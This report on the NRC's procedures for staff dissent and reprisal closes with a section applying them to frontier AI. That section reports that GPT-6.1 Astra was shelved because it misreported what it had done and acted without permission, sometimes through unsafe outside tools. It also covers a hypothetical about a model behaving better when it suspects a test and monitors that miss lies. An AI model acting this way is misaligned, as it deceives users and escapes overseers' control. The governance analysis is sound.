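Harrison sorted the concerns he collected by the role of the person who raised them. Filers mostly worried about whether the process reached the right answer, while the managers who decided cases mostly worried about how much time it took. He called this the biggest challenge of the project, because the NRC needed a better process that also used fewer staff hours.

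His main solution was to accept every DPO and vary the amount of work spent on each. Senior managers strongly agreed that the agency should not make it harder to file. A small group of experts would quickly assess how urgent, significant and complex each accepted DPO was. A decision-maker could then skip the panel if the issue repeated an old one, there was nothing new to consider and the earlier review had been thorough. A simple new issue might need only one or two reviewers. The filer could still appeal in every case.

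Harrison also recommended an ombudsman, someone skilled at settling conflicts who would coach both sides and later ask them how the process had gone. NASA, the Food and Drug Administration and the drug company Pfizer all had one. He expected an ombudsman to deal with more of the complaints than any other change would, because he traced many of them to poor communication and a lack of trust.

The agency adopted some of his 20 recommendations, including the Tiger Team and the filers' own ratings of their DPOs. By April 2019, the NRC was running a month-long campaign to explain to employees what had recently changed. It advertised speakers from NASA and the Department of Energy (NRC, 2019).

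### The March 2026 revision

The latest revision takes Harrison's idea of matching effort to importance much further. Congress prompted it in the ADVANCE Act, which told the NRC to make the effect of a differing opinion on decisions and schedules "commensurate with the safety significance" of that opinion. The agency described its new approach in the July 2025 report, began with interim policy changes, and launched the revised programme on 6 March 2026.

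Employees are still expected to start with informal discussions and the open-door policy. If they then file, the NRC applies a screening tool that rates the issue as low, medium or high in safety significance. The 2025 report sets out what happens next:

- **Low.** The agency records the issue and closes it without further action.
- **Medium.** Reviewers look for gaps in the regulations or guidance and for possible violations, then advise the decision-maker.
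- **High.** The issue moves to another process, such as the one the NRC uses to make quick decisions about newly discovered risks at reactors.

The agency also decided to abolish appeals. In the 2025 report it promised to finish non-concurrences within 20 days and DPOs within 30. In March, King gave targets of up to 15 and 21 business days, which are about the same if the 2025 targets were in calendar days.

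King said the NRC made the change because it had been slow and because many of the issues were "not all that safety significant". He said the agency would also save time by checking whether it had already dealt with the same issue, and by having the people assigned to a case work on nothing else until they finish. In the past they had to fit the work around their normal jobs. King said none of this would make the reviews less thorough.

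Giving reviewers time to do the work is an obvious improvement, and a quick answer helps the filer as well as the applicant. Moving urgent issues into a faster process may also help make up for the lack of a stay. But the two pilots are weak evidence that the new process works, because they showed only that managers could decide two non-concurrences in an average of 7.5 business days, not whether the decisions were correct.

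The screening tool carries the most risk because people who file an objection often disagree with their managers about how significant the problem is, so whoever applies the tool may settle the dispute before anyone has studied it. Lu's estimates of the risk from diluted water at NuScale varied by a factor of 100, and his managers thought the dangerous scenarios required several unlikely failures. A reviewer could have rated his objection differently depending on whose assumptions they used. The medium category fits objections like Peck's better, because he argued mainly that Diablo Canyon violated its licence, and reviewers are supposed to look for violations.

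Speed could also limit the kinds of evidence reviewers can collect. The peer review in the Diablo Canyon case and the steam generator panel's seven months of work could not have been done in 21 business days, and the reactor safeguards committee meets too rarely to guarantee advice in time. If a DPO is complicated but not urgent enough for the high category, reviewers may have to rely on what the agency already knows, which the filer is often questioning.

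#### The case for ending appeals

The NRC justified ending appeals by citing its figure that only one in 25 had changed the outcome. It told Congress that the effort spent on appeals was out of proportion to their value, and that the right level of management should decide disputes earlier. The figure supports the claim that appeals rarely reverse a decision. In many of those 25 cases, the EDO probably repeated work that a competent panel had already done.

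An appeal can be useful without changing the outcome, as the follow-up work in the fuel facilities case showed. Directors also have a reason to explain their decisions carefully if they know the Executive Director for Operations may read them. A count of reversals does not measure that effect. If the office whose position is in dispute still makes the only decision, the agency has removed its main protection against a director who will not admit a mistake.

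The NRC could have kept appeals for a narrower set of cases, such as when the panel disagreed with the director or the filer had new evidence. Harrison had proposed shorter reviews on the understanding that people could still appeal.

#### Outside advice

The NRC also had some outside support for scaling its reviews. Brittany Morgan and Sarah Cole wrote Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*, published in October 2025, after a workshop and individual interviews that spring. The participants, who included former commissioners, senior leaders and staff, discussed dissent as only one part of the agency's culture.

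The Nuclear Innovation Alliance advised the NRC to keep improving the timeliness of DPOs, to improve internal communication during them, and to create "off-ramps", ways to settle a dispute without escalating it. It also said the agency should "continue to scale" its responses to both kinds of dissent, endorsing a change already under way. Its advice reflects the experience of people who knew the agency well, but it is not a separate measurement of how well the procedures worked. The group also supports advanced reactors, whose developers want faster decisions.

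### Congress asks for the dissents

The revision took effect while the agency was rewriting most of its rules, so employees had unusually many new positions to object to. Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, the senior minority-party members of the House and Senate subcommittees that fund the NRC, asked its chairman, Ho Nieh, about that work in a letter of 18 September (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents that the agency was revising under Executive Order 14300.

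Kaptur and Murray supported efficient regulation but doubted that the NRC had properly considered the combined effect of so many changes. They were especially worried about a proposal to drop the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". Among their 17 requests, they asked for every non-concurrence and DPO about any rule, guidance, oversight change or reorganisation under the order, with management's response to each. They also wanted the reactor safeguards committee's letters on the same subjects, the staff's replies and the commissioners' votes. They gave Nieh 15 days, until 3 October.

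A complete account of staff dissent would be more useful than the totals the NRC has published. It would link the objections to a defined set of decisions and put each objection next to the reply, so readers could judge whether managers had addressed its technical substance. It would include forms the public has never seen, such as the one from Region III about the inspection threshold. The NRC would have good reason to protect the filers' names, since some may have chosen not to make their objections public.

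A short list of dissents would be difficult to interpret. It might mean that the staff broadly agreed with the new rules, that managers had fixed problems while the drafts were circulating, or that employees who disagreed had decided it was safer not to put their names on a form.

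## Fear of reprisal and objections raised outside the channels

An engineer who files a non-concurrence or a differing professional opinion (DPO) signs a criticism of colleagues' work, and often criticizes a manager who will influence the engineer's next appraisal. The NRC forbids reprisal, but many employees have said in its surveys that they don't trust the ban. But in two of the best-known disputes, staff worked outside the formal procedures for reasons that seem to have had little to do with fear.

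### The protections on paper

The NRC's 2023 directive on DPOs defines reprisal as harassment, intimidation, retaliation or discrimination by a manager or a colleague. Managers must make sure appraisals and proposed personnel actions do not penalise anyone for taking part in a DPO. They must also act on complaints of reprisal, which can mean referring them to the Inspector General. Employees keep a separate right to take a safety concern to the Inspector General, to Congress or to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that protects federal whistleblowers.

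An employee who wants confidentiality can file a DPO through a manager, including the manager of the Differing Views Program. There is no similar option for non-concurrences, which Harrison considered impractical to keep confidential. Colleagues who had worked on the same draft could often guess who had objected.

Since 2020 the agency has also had a policy for handling allegations of retaliation against people who raise safety concerns. The human resources office runs it. Congress separately requires federal agencies to write whistleblower protection into supervisors' performance standards, as an NRC letter to the Senate (2023) explains.

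The law is less clear than the directive. The Energy Reorganization Act protects workers who raise nuclear safety concerns, and the NRC used to tell its own staff that the act covered them. But guidance from the Labor Department, which handles complaints under the act, indicates that the government's immunity from many legal claims probably prevents the department from investigating the NRC. In 2017 the NRC removed mention of this protection from its mandatory training. The whistleblower laws for federal employees still cover its staff.

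### What employees told the surveys

The Inspector General surveys all NRC staff about safety culture every few years, and the federal personnel office surveys employees across the government every year. The NRC's Office of Enforcement compiled results from both surveys in a study of reprisal, which the agency released in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018).

| Statement | Agreed earlier | Agreed later |
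|---|---|---|
| It is safe to speak up most of the time | 45% in 1998 | 77% in 2015 |
| The truth can go up the chain of command without fear of reprisal | 37% in 2002 | 64% in 2015 |
| My managers actively try to detect and prevent retaliation | 57% in 2012 | 49% in 2015 |
| I can raise concerns without fear of negative consequences | 65% in 2016 | 69% in 2017 |

The climate for dissent had clearly improved since 1994, when some employees said that filing a formal objection was "suicidal to your career". But the first two measures had barely changed since 2009. The response rate to the Inspector General's survey fell from 87 percent in 2009 to 70 percent in 2015, so small changes are hard to interpret.

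In 2015 about 62 percent of employees said they would be willing to use a non-concurrence or a DPO, and about 15 percent said they would not. Of the unwilling, 82 percent gave fear of negative consequences as a reason. They made up about 12 percent of everyone who answered, which would be roughly 370 people in a workforce of 3,000. Most of them would never have had a reason to file, but the NRC receives so few objections that losing a handful each year would matter.

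It is less clear how many employees thought that filing would damage their careers. The Office of Enforcement wrote that about a third did in 2015. David Lochbaum, a nuclear safety specialist then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, put the figure for 2012 at 18 percent, in a post that readers could check against the published surveys.

Lochbaum's post *Chillin' at the NRC* (2015) is hard to reconcile with the Office of Enforcement's account. Either fear rose sharply in three years or one account is based on a misreading of the answers. The survey asked employees whether they agreed that filing has "no negative effect on career development", and the negative wording makes the answers easy to read backwards. About half of the employees did not know, which is unsurprising given how few had ever filed.

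### What people who had filed reported

Surveys of the whole workforce mostly measure the reputation of the two procedures. To learn what happened to people who used the procedures, the Office of Enforcement sent anonymous surveys to employees whose cases had closed by the end of 2013, and again to those whose cases closed from 2014 to 2016.

Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) published some figures on filers early. Three quarters of those who answered reported poor performance reviews after objecting. Sixty-three percent felt excluded from work activities, 25 percent thought managers had passed them over for promotion, and the same share reported verbal abuse by supervisors or colleagues. Only 32 percent said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding.

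These are the perceptions of a small group of volunteers. Government Executive also reported that the Inspector General had substantiated several claims about poor reviews, but the 2010 audit had linked none of the lower ratings to the filing. An employee whose appraisal drops just after raising an objection may never be able to prove why, and colleagues who hear about it may conclude that the objection was the reason.

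When the NRC released its study in 2018, it blacked out the filers' answers, explaining that so few people had filed, some of them publicly, that the percentages could identify individuals. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, published an unredacted page from a confidential source. He worked out from the percentages that nine DPO filers had probably answered the first survey. Everyone who answered the second survey reported a negative consequence, but that could have been only one person.

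Lochbaum called the agency's reason for the redactions bogus, because people had answered anonymously. He was right that the page named nobody, but the agency's concern had some basis. If 100 percent of respondents gave the same answer, anyone known to have responded has lost their anonymity.

### The 2018 study and the NRC's reply

Renee Pedersen, who managed the DPO programme during the Diablo Canyon case, wrote the study. She sent it to her director on 12 January 2018 and retired at the end of the month. She drew on existing surveys, records of complaints, the agency's policies, advice from other organisations, and discussions with a group of staff from several offices and the employees' union, but did not conduct a new survey.

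She asked those offices how many complaints they had received of reprisal for raising safety concerns or differing views. Their answers suggested about five in three years. Over a similar period, the NRC received an average of 150 discrimination allegations a year from the industry it regulates, mostly from employees and contractors of plant owners.

The industry is much larger than the NRC, so the two numbers do not show which workplace was worse. The low internal count is also weak evidence that reprisal was rare, because nobody kept a central record and an employee could complain to any of several offices. Pedersen thought some employees would stay silent because they expected disbelief, inaction or more retaliation. None of the surveys of the whole workforce had asked employees whether they had experienced reprisal themselves.

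She found that the data did not conclusively show that reprisal was pervasive or that the NRC had a "chilled work environment". The agency uses that term when a fear of speaking up affects more than an isolated person. But she concluded that perceived reprisal might keep employees from raising concerns.

The main weakness she identified was procedural. The NRC's detailed process for investigating harassment covered harassment based on characteristics such as race or sex, but not harassment over a technical disagreement. The DPO and non-concurrence directives banned reprisal but gave no one the authority to investigate it. The Inspector General could refer a complaint back to the managers it was about.

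Pedersen offered nine options for improvement, though some members of the group thought several were unnecessary. Lochbaum asked for the study in February 2018. The NRC withheld all of it in its first *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), dated 2 April. It released a redacted version on 27 June, eight days after Victor McCree, then the executive director for operations (EDO), told staff to act on seven of the nine options.

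McCree did not adopt an annual award for people who support open discussion or a panel to check proposed personnel actions for signs of retaliation before they took effect. Several reactor owners already used such panels. The owners of the Salem and Hope Creek plants in New Jersey told the NRC in 2004 that they had created one to review discipline, promotions and transfers. A panel at the NRC would have been a useful protection because it is much easier to stop a bad appraisal than to prove afterwards why a manager wrote it.

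Congress then required a progress report. NRC's *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations* described the study as "not a consensus product" and not the agency's final view of the climate for raising concerns. It cited existing protections, including annual training and grievance procedures. A group of managers had compared recent surveys, found neutral to slightly positive trends in employees' willingness to use the Differing Views Program, and recommended no further areas for action.

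One of the seven options was to ask all employees whether they had experienced reprisal. The NRC marked both of its tasks for this option as complete because managers had reviewed the old surveys and staff had suggested questions for the next one. Nobody had yet asked employees the question, and the Inspector General had postponed the next survey to fiscal year 2020.

The agency was also planning a neutral fact-finding process for allegations of retaliation, which probably led to the 2020 policy. That policy fills an obvious gap, but the human resources office runs it, and Pedersen had warned that employees might see that office as being on management's side.

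### The standard for reactor owners

The NRC expects the companies it regulates to let workers raise safety concerns freely. In a 1996 policy statement, the Commission called retaliation "unacceptable and unlawful" and warned that even the perception of it could discourage other workers. If the agency finds a problem, it can send the company a "chilling effect letter" to make sure managers deal with it. In 2026 it sent one to Holtec, a nuclear company that owns several closed plants, after an inspection found a chilled work environment (NRC, 2026).

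The NRC's rule of thumb is that a company's managers may need to act if 20 percent or more of employees indicate a fear of retaliation. Pedersen estimated from the surveys that about 20 percent of the NRC's own employees believed speaking up could lead to reprisal, which is roughly the level at which the agency would start asking a reactor owner questions.

Lochbaum had made a similar argument in 2015. He compared the NRC's 2012 survey with one from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which the NRC kept closed until the spring of 2004, partly because of the plant's safety culture. At Davis-Besse, 70 percent of workers felt free to raise concerns with management, while at the NRC 69 percent were willing to use the formal dissent procedures.

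The comparison is suggestive but rough, because talking to a manager is a much smaller step than filing a DPO. Lochbaum also wrote that 39 out of 100 NRC workers did not believe they could take the truth up the chain of command, though that figure includes people who were undecided. His stronger point was that the NRC could keep Davis-Besse closed until its owner improved, while nobody had similar power over the NRC.

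### Since 2025

ProPublica counted 443 departures from the NRC and 57 arrivals between late January 2025 and mid-February 2026. Losses were especially heavy among staff with ten or more years' experience and in the teams that handle reactor and materials safety. Career officials told ProPublica that some colleagues were afraid to dissent because they might lose their jobs. The NRC declined to comment.

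These accounts come from unnamed people and do not show how widespread the fear is. The departures do not show it either, because the administration had ordered the agency to shrink. In an earlier exit survey, covering January 2014 to March 2017, only 7 percent of respondents cited fear of reprisal as a factor in leaving. The government-wide survey would have been the easiest way to check for a change, but the personnel office cancelled it in 2025.

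The departures could reduce dissent even if nobody is afraid, because experienced engineers are more likely to recognise a weak analysis and have less to lose by objecting to it.

### Davis-Besse, 2001

In a pressurised water reactor, the control rods enter through metal nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel. Davis-Besse had 69 of them. In 2001 the industry discovered that such nozzles could crack around their circumference. If a crack grew far enough, the pressure inside the vessel could eject the nozzle, and cooling water would escape through the hole.

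The NRC asked owners of vulnerable plants to inspect the nozzles by 31 December. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the end of March. Staff drafted an order to shut down the plant by the December deadline, and on 21 November the EDO sent it to the commissioners for information. Travers wrote in the covering memo, *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01*, that the staff intended to issue the order after at least five working days. Instead, the staff compromised with FirstEnergy, which agreed to shut the plant down on 16 February 2002.

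Before that decision, a manager asked for a show of hands at a staff meeting. Three technical reviewers wanted to issue the order, but the managers present, who outnumbered them, did not. One of the three, risk analyst Steven Long, later explained his position to the commissioners in a memo, *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision* (Long, 2003).

#### Long's objections

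Managers had justified the delay with guidance on how much risk a plant may add when it asks to change its licence. They calculated that 47 more days of operation would add an acceptably small amount. Long replied that the risk had begun before 1 January. By the same calculation, the 150 days between the NRC's request and the December deadline would already have been too long.

He also thought that managers had quietly relaxed the safety standard. The regulations require an "extremely low probability" of a gross rupture in the system that holds the reactor's cooling water, but he argued that the agency had in effect tolerated a chance of core damage of at least one in 10,000 per reactor per year.

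Long gave an example of how loose the limit was. The United States had 69 pressurised water reactors, and he estimated that a plant about to eject a nozzle had about a three in 1,000 chance of core damage. If two plants ejected a nozzle every year, the average added risk per reactor would be 2 × 0.003 ÷ 69, or about one in 11,500. The limit would therefore allow two ejections a year.

The risk model was also unreliable. The company analysed 65 of the nozzles and left out the four at the centre of the lid, where it did not expect this kind of crack to eject a nozzle. It did not consider serious corrosion of the lid.

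Long's last argument was legal. Managers thought they could not presume Davis-Besse was leaking until somebody found a leak. Long pointed out that the order would only have forced an inspection, and that all six similar plants had already turned out to have leaks. Requiring proof of a leak before ordering an inspection was circular, because the inspection was needed to get the proof.

#### What the inspection found

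On 7 March 2002, during the shutdown, FirstEnergy discovered that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a deep cavity in the steel lid. GAO (2004), a report by Congress's audit agency, called it the most serious safety issue in the commercial nuclear industry since the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The report includes a picture of rust and boric acid on the lid that an NRC inspector had seen during a shutdown in 2000.

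The cavity supported Long's more general argument that the agency knew too little about the lid to rely on a calculation. It did not prove him right about the nozzles. None had been ejected, and everyone at the meeting, including Long, had agreed that an ejection before 16 February was unlikely. The order would also have led to the cavity's discovery several weeks earlier.

The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, objected to the Inspector General's description of the case. He wrote in NRC (2003) that the draft order was not the staff's final analysis, and that the staff had prepared it in case they needed one while staying open to new information from the company. George Mulley of the Inspector General's office defended the report's accuracy to the trade magazine ENR, but also said that it had not accused the staff of sacrificing public safety. The agency later complained to the auditors in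 NRC (2004) that their draft report lacked balance.

#### Why a show of hands and not a form

Long described arguments and a show of hands but did not mention a formal filing by himself or either of the other two reviewers. His memo suggests some reasons why they might not have filed. He had already made his case to the manager who called for the vote, and he expected that manager to weigh the arguments instead of counting hands, so he may well have thought that a formal filing would add nothing.

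The procedures also suited the situation poorly. The non-concurrence process did not begin until 2006. The managers had decided not to issue a document, and according to Long, the agency did not explain its reasoning in a letter to the company until December 2002. Staff could have filed a differing professional view, but the dispute was about a 47-day delay, and most offices took longer than the 49-day goal to decide such filings.

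Fear does not explain Long's case well, since he later signed a six-page criticism of his managers and sent it to all five commissioners, though by then the plant had been shut for a year. If someone had written down the reviewers' reasons before the vote and required a written reply, managers would at least have had to explain why the 47 days should count but not the previous 150.

### Going outside

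Employees who distrust the formal procedures, or find them too slow, can take a concern elsewhere. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Inspector General* (Lochbaum, 2016) reviewed almost 20 years of reports to Congress and found that the share of allegations from non-managerial NRC staff rose from under 10 percent in the late 1990s to more than 25 percent, while the share from managers fell from nearly 40 percent to under 5 percent. Lochbaum could not explain the change. One possibility he raised was that staff had once asked their supervisors to pass concerns on and now went to the Inspector General themselves.

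He also wrote in 2018 that in every year but one since he joined the Union of Concerned Scientists in 1996, more NRC employees had contacted him than workers from all nuclear plants combined. An advocate known for publicising such complaints will naturally attract them, but these employees went to an outsider despite having at least three official ways to raise a concern.

#### The seven engineers

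Seven NRC electrical engineers went outside the dissent procedures in 2016 under their own names. Their concern arose from an event at the Byron plant in Illinois on 30 January 2012, when an insulator broke in the switchyard and cut one of the three phases of the power supply from the grid.

Large electric motors need all three phases, which are alternating currents out of step with one another. If one is missing, the motor draws too much current from the other two and can overheat or shut off. A plant has spare safety pumps in case one fails, but a fault in the shared supply can disable several at once.

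Emergency diesel generators are supposed to take over when the grid supply fails. At Byron the reactor shut down automatically, but the protective relays did not respond to the loss of a single phase, so the generators did not take over. After about eight minutes, operators identified the problem and disconnected the grid by hand, and the generators then supplied the safety equipment.

The NRC asked other plants about the weakness that summer, and the industry began a voluntary programme to install equipment that could detect a missing phase. The work was still unfinished four years after the event. In February 2016 the seven engineers, acting as private citizens, petitioned the NRC to order plants to correct the problem or shut down. They used the rule that lets anyone ask the agency for enforcement action, which environmental groups later used over Diablo Canyon.

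A petition probably suited their complaint better than a DPO. The NRC already agreed that the fault was real, so the engineers were mainly disputing how quickly and how firmly the agency was acting. A petition directly requests an order and, unlike a DPO, is normally public from the start.

The NRC did not order the plants to shut down. It continued to rely on the voluntary programme and sent inspectors to check the new equipment. The engineers got much of the technical protection they wanted, but without the orders that would have made it compulsory. The programme had begun before they petitioned, so it is hard to say how much their petition changed.

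## Staff dissent procedures for decisions on frontier AI

The seven engineers could petition for an order over the fault at Byron because the NRC licenses every commercial reactor in the United States. No federal agency licenses frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, so a researcher who thinks a model is not ready for release mostly has to persuade the company that built it.

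Safety staff at a developer, who run the tests and write or review the argument for release, could use a procedure like the NRC's. So could reviewers at a public body that examines a developer's evidence. A little of this outside review already happens. OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-5.5 to government testers in Britain and the United States, according to its answers to a company survey in the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit critical of the AI race. The testers can warn the company about what they find, but the company decides whether to release the model.

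The disputed document would often be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim might be that a model is safe to sell as an office assistant. Smaller claims support it, for instance that the model does not deceive users and that monitoring would catch it if it did, and each has its own evidence. A reviewer can accept every test result and still doubt that the results support the claim.

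Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff write a safety case once a model could pose a risk of severe harm without safeguards. The "appropriate governance function", which the company does not identify, must accept the remaining risk before outside release. Models that might be stealthy enough to undermine human control go through a less demanding process. Such a model can pass if the company judges that it very probably lacks the tendencies that would make it dangerous, a judgment on which two careful researchers could easily disagree.

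### Wrongdoing and honest disagreement

Most of the channels these people have are for whistleblowing. A whistleblower reports that somebody broke a law, a company policy or a public promise, and an investigator can close the case if nobody did. Professional disagreement needs a different kind of response. When John Ma objected to the AP1000 shield building, he and his managers agreed on the test result and nobody alleged misconduct, so an investigator would have found no breach. Ma needed someone to review the engineering.

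OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns", which include weak safeguards and gaps in testing. The company aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest before assigning it, and normally gives an update within 30 days. It sets no deadline for safety concerns. Its compliance team consults experts on these concerns and can take them to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or a committee of the board. Staff can also use an anonymous line, which OpenAI introduced in April 2024.

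The compliance team checks whether the right people are making or have made the decision, with enough information. This is useful, but the team could be satisfied on both points without anyone answering the objection. OpenAI promises to tell the employee when the review is over, but does not promise to give technical reasons. It also tells staff that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is true, but a reviewer who has found a mistake in a calculation still needs someone to check the calculation.

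Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three channels for staff: an emergency alert system, a general forum for safety concerns, and an anonymous line for suspected violations of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that the published policy for the anonymous line does not cover all misconduct. In March, Anthropic (2026) posted a revision that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation, which would help a reviewer who is unsure whether weak tests break the rules. A reviewer who thinks the company followed its rules but still reached the wrong conclusion can use the general forum, where Anthropic promises confidentiality but not a written answer.

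Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. In its code of conduct, Google tells staff to report suspected violations through a helpline, and lets them write to the board's audit committee about misconduct by the most senior executives. Google DeepMind described broader internal policies in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). It said these also cover credible safety concerns when no specific rule has been broken. It also said that the staff who handle reports include AI experts and can hire outside experts without management's approval, and that employees should get a final outcome within 90 days. On paper, the expertise and the deadline make the process more like a DPO, but outsiders cannot read the policies.

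The law mostly covers wrongdoing and grave danger. SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, protects employees who work on risk assessment, safety management or incident response when they tell the authorities about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk (Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, 2025). Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the employee who made the report (CEB, *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California’s TFAIA*, 2026).

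The European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool in November 2025 for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the Californian and European rules for staff at AI companies.

| Channel | What a reviewer who thinks the tests are too weak could do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety concerns | Ask for a review, which need not answer the technical point |
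| Anthropic, anonymous line | Report it if weak tests would violate the scaling policy |
| Anthropic, general forum | Raise it, with no promise of a written answer |
| Google DeepMind, internal policies | Probably raise it, under rules that outsiders cannot read |
| California's SB 53 | Report it if it violates the act or points to a catastrophic danger |
| EU reporting tool | Report it if it may breach the AI Act |

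A staff disagreement can become a legal matter. SB 53 bans large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. If a company tells the public that its tests rule out such a risk after its reviewer has shown that they can't, the reviewer might have a violation to report, and a written objection would be important evidence.

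Company policies protect staff less than a statute does. AIWI warns that these policies create enforceable rights only if they explicitly say so, and that US technology companies usually keep broad discretion to dismiss people.

In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute scored whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 features. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4. Google scored 5 on the right to appeal the outcome of an investigation, and the other two scored 0. All three scored 0 for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work. These scores are rough, because the institute gives a 0 when it has no information. It also gave OpenAI a 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, even though OpenAI's policy describes it.

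The institute would like at least 70 percent of a company's staff to agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The NRC scored 69 percent on a similar question in 2017. The index lists no such survey result for any AI company.

### What outsiders learned about GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had been aiming for an October launch. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, The Wall Street Journal) reported that researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing.

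Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was not always honest about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even if that might be unsafe. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) reports a similar account from The New York Times.

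The researchers' concerns reached people who could act on them, and the company acted, which is a good outcome. But these accounts do not show whether anybody dissented. Testers may have reported bad scores that every manager accepted, or a few researchers may have used the Raising Concerns Policy or an ordinary meeting to argue against a launch that their managers wanted. The accounts also omit the score that would have been good enough.

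The case also gives a one-sided picture of how OpenAI handles objections, because a cancelled launch makes news. If a researcher objects and loses, the public sees only a new model. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026), and outsiders cannot tell from the release whether anyone at the company opposed it.

The NRC's records are patchy, but a completed non-concurrence produces a form that outsiders can at least request under the Freedom of Information Act. That act does not apply to private companies. An AI developer could still publish, with each model release, how many formal objections it received, what they were about and whether managers accepted them.

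### A hypothetical objection

In an invented example, a company wants to sell a model that does office work unattended. Its staff claim in the safety case that tests rule out significant deception. They gave the model 3,000 simulated tasks, and it never hid what it had done. A reviewer who has to sign the safety case doubts the claim.

If a model shows no failures in 3,000 tests, its failure rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If the model hid something in a fraction *p* of tasks, the chance of seeing no cases in 3,000 independent tests would be (1 − *p*)^3000, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about one in 1,000. At that rate, if customers gave the model a million tasks a day, it would deceive them about 1,000 times a day.

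The reviewer has also read the transcripts. In 1,200 of them, the model wrote that the task looked like a test. It might behave better when a task looks like a test, so the reviewer would exclude those transcripts. That leaves 1,800 tests and a limit of about one in 600, or roughly 1,700 cases a day. This limit still depends on the tests resembling customers' work, and all of them were much shorter than the longest jobs the company plans to sell.

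The reviewer objects after some colleagues have signed, but before the company's head of safety gives the final signature. The procedure borrows its hold on that signature from the NRC's non-concurrence process and its panel from the NRC's Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) program.

| Part of the form | What the reviewer writes |
|---|---|
| Position disputed | "Tests rule out significant deception" |
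| Reasons | 1,200 tests may not count, the rest allow a rate of one in 600, and none covers long tasks |
| Possible harm | Customers rely on work that the model did not do, or did without permission |
| What to do instead | Run disguised tests based on real work, and keep the model off long tasks until someone has tested them |
| Earlier discussion | Raised with the head of testing two days ago |
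| Expertise needed | Statistics and test design, with two suggested panel members |

A coordinator drafts a summary that asks whether the model is deceptive. The reviewer rejects this wording because they never claimed the model was deceptive, and they agree on three questions instead: whether the 1,200 tests should count, whether short tasks are a fair sample, and whether the results justify the words "rule out". With the first wording, the panel could report that it found no deception and leave the reviewer's objection unanswered. Something similar happened to Michael Peck, who argued that Diablo Canyon violated its licence and got an answer that relied heavily on the plant being safe.

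A senior researcher from another part of the company chairs a panel of three. The other two members are one of the reviewer's nominees and an outside tester who has signed a confidentiality agreement. No member worked on the safety case or reports to the executive in charge of the launch. They get the transcripts, the model and enough computing time to run their own tests.

In seven business days the panel runs 1,000 new tasks, copied from employees' real work and stripped of signs that they are tests, and the model hides nothing in any of them. The panel tells the company that this is reassuring, but that 1,000 clean results, taken alone, only exclude rates of concealment above about one in 330. It agrees that the 1,200 suspect tests should not count. The company had argued that the model behaved equally well whether or not it suspected a test, but because neither group had any failures,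 comparing them cannot show whether suspicion made a difference. The panel has no time to study tasks that last several days.

The company's head of safety must answer all three questions in writing. The head of safety replaces "rule out" with the calculated limit and approves the release on the condition that the model does not work unattended for more than an hour and that a second system monitors its reports to customers. Everyone who has already signed the safety case receives the form and can reconsider.

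The reviewer appeals to a committee of the board, because a monitor that reads only the model's own reports would miss a lie in them. The committee upholds the release but requires that the monitor compare the reports with computer logs, and it sets a date for tests on longer tasks.

The company has answered two of the three questions, even though the reviewer has not stopped the launch or shown that the model deceives anyone. It has postponed the question about long tasks and is limiting the model's use in the meantime.

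A public body could follow the same steps when one of its reviewers disagrees with its assessment of a safety case. The official who signs the assessment would rule on the objection, and someone who had not supervised the work would hear any appeal. The objection could delay the body's report, but it could not delay a release unless the law let the body block one.

### Ten months against seven weeks

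Until March 2026, the NRC aimed to resolve a differing professional opinion and its appeal within 212 business days, or about ten months, not counting the 15 business days the employee had to file the appeal. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. At that pace, a company could release six models in the time the NRC's old process allowed for one objection, and might withdraw the disputed model before the process ended.

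The rules can also change quickly. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and revised it on 2 April, 29 April and 26 May.

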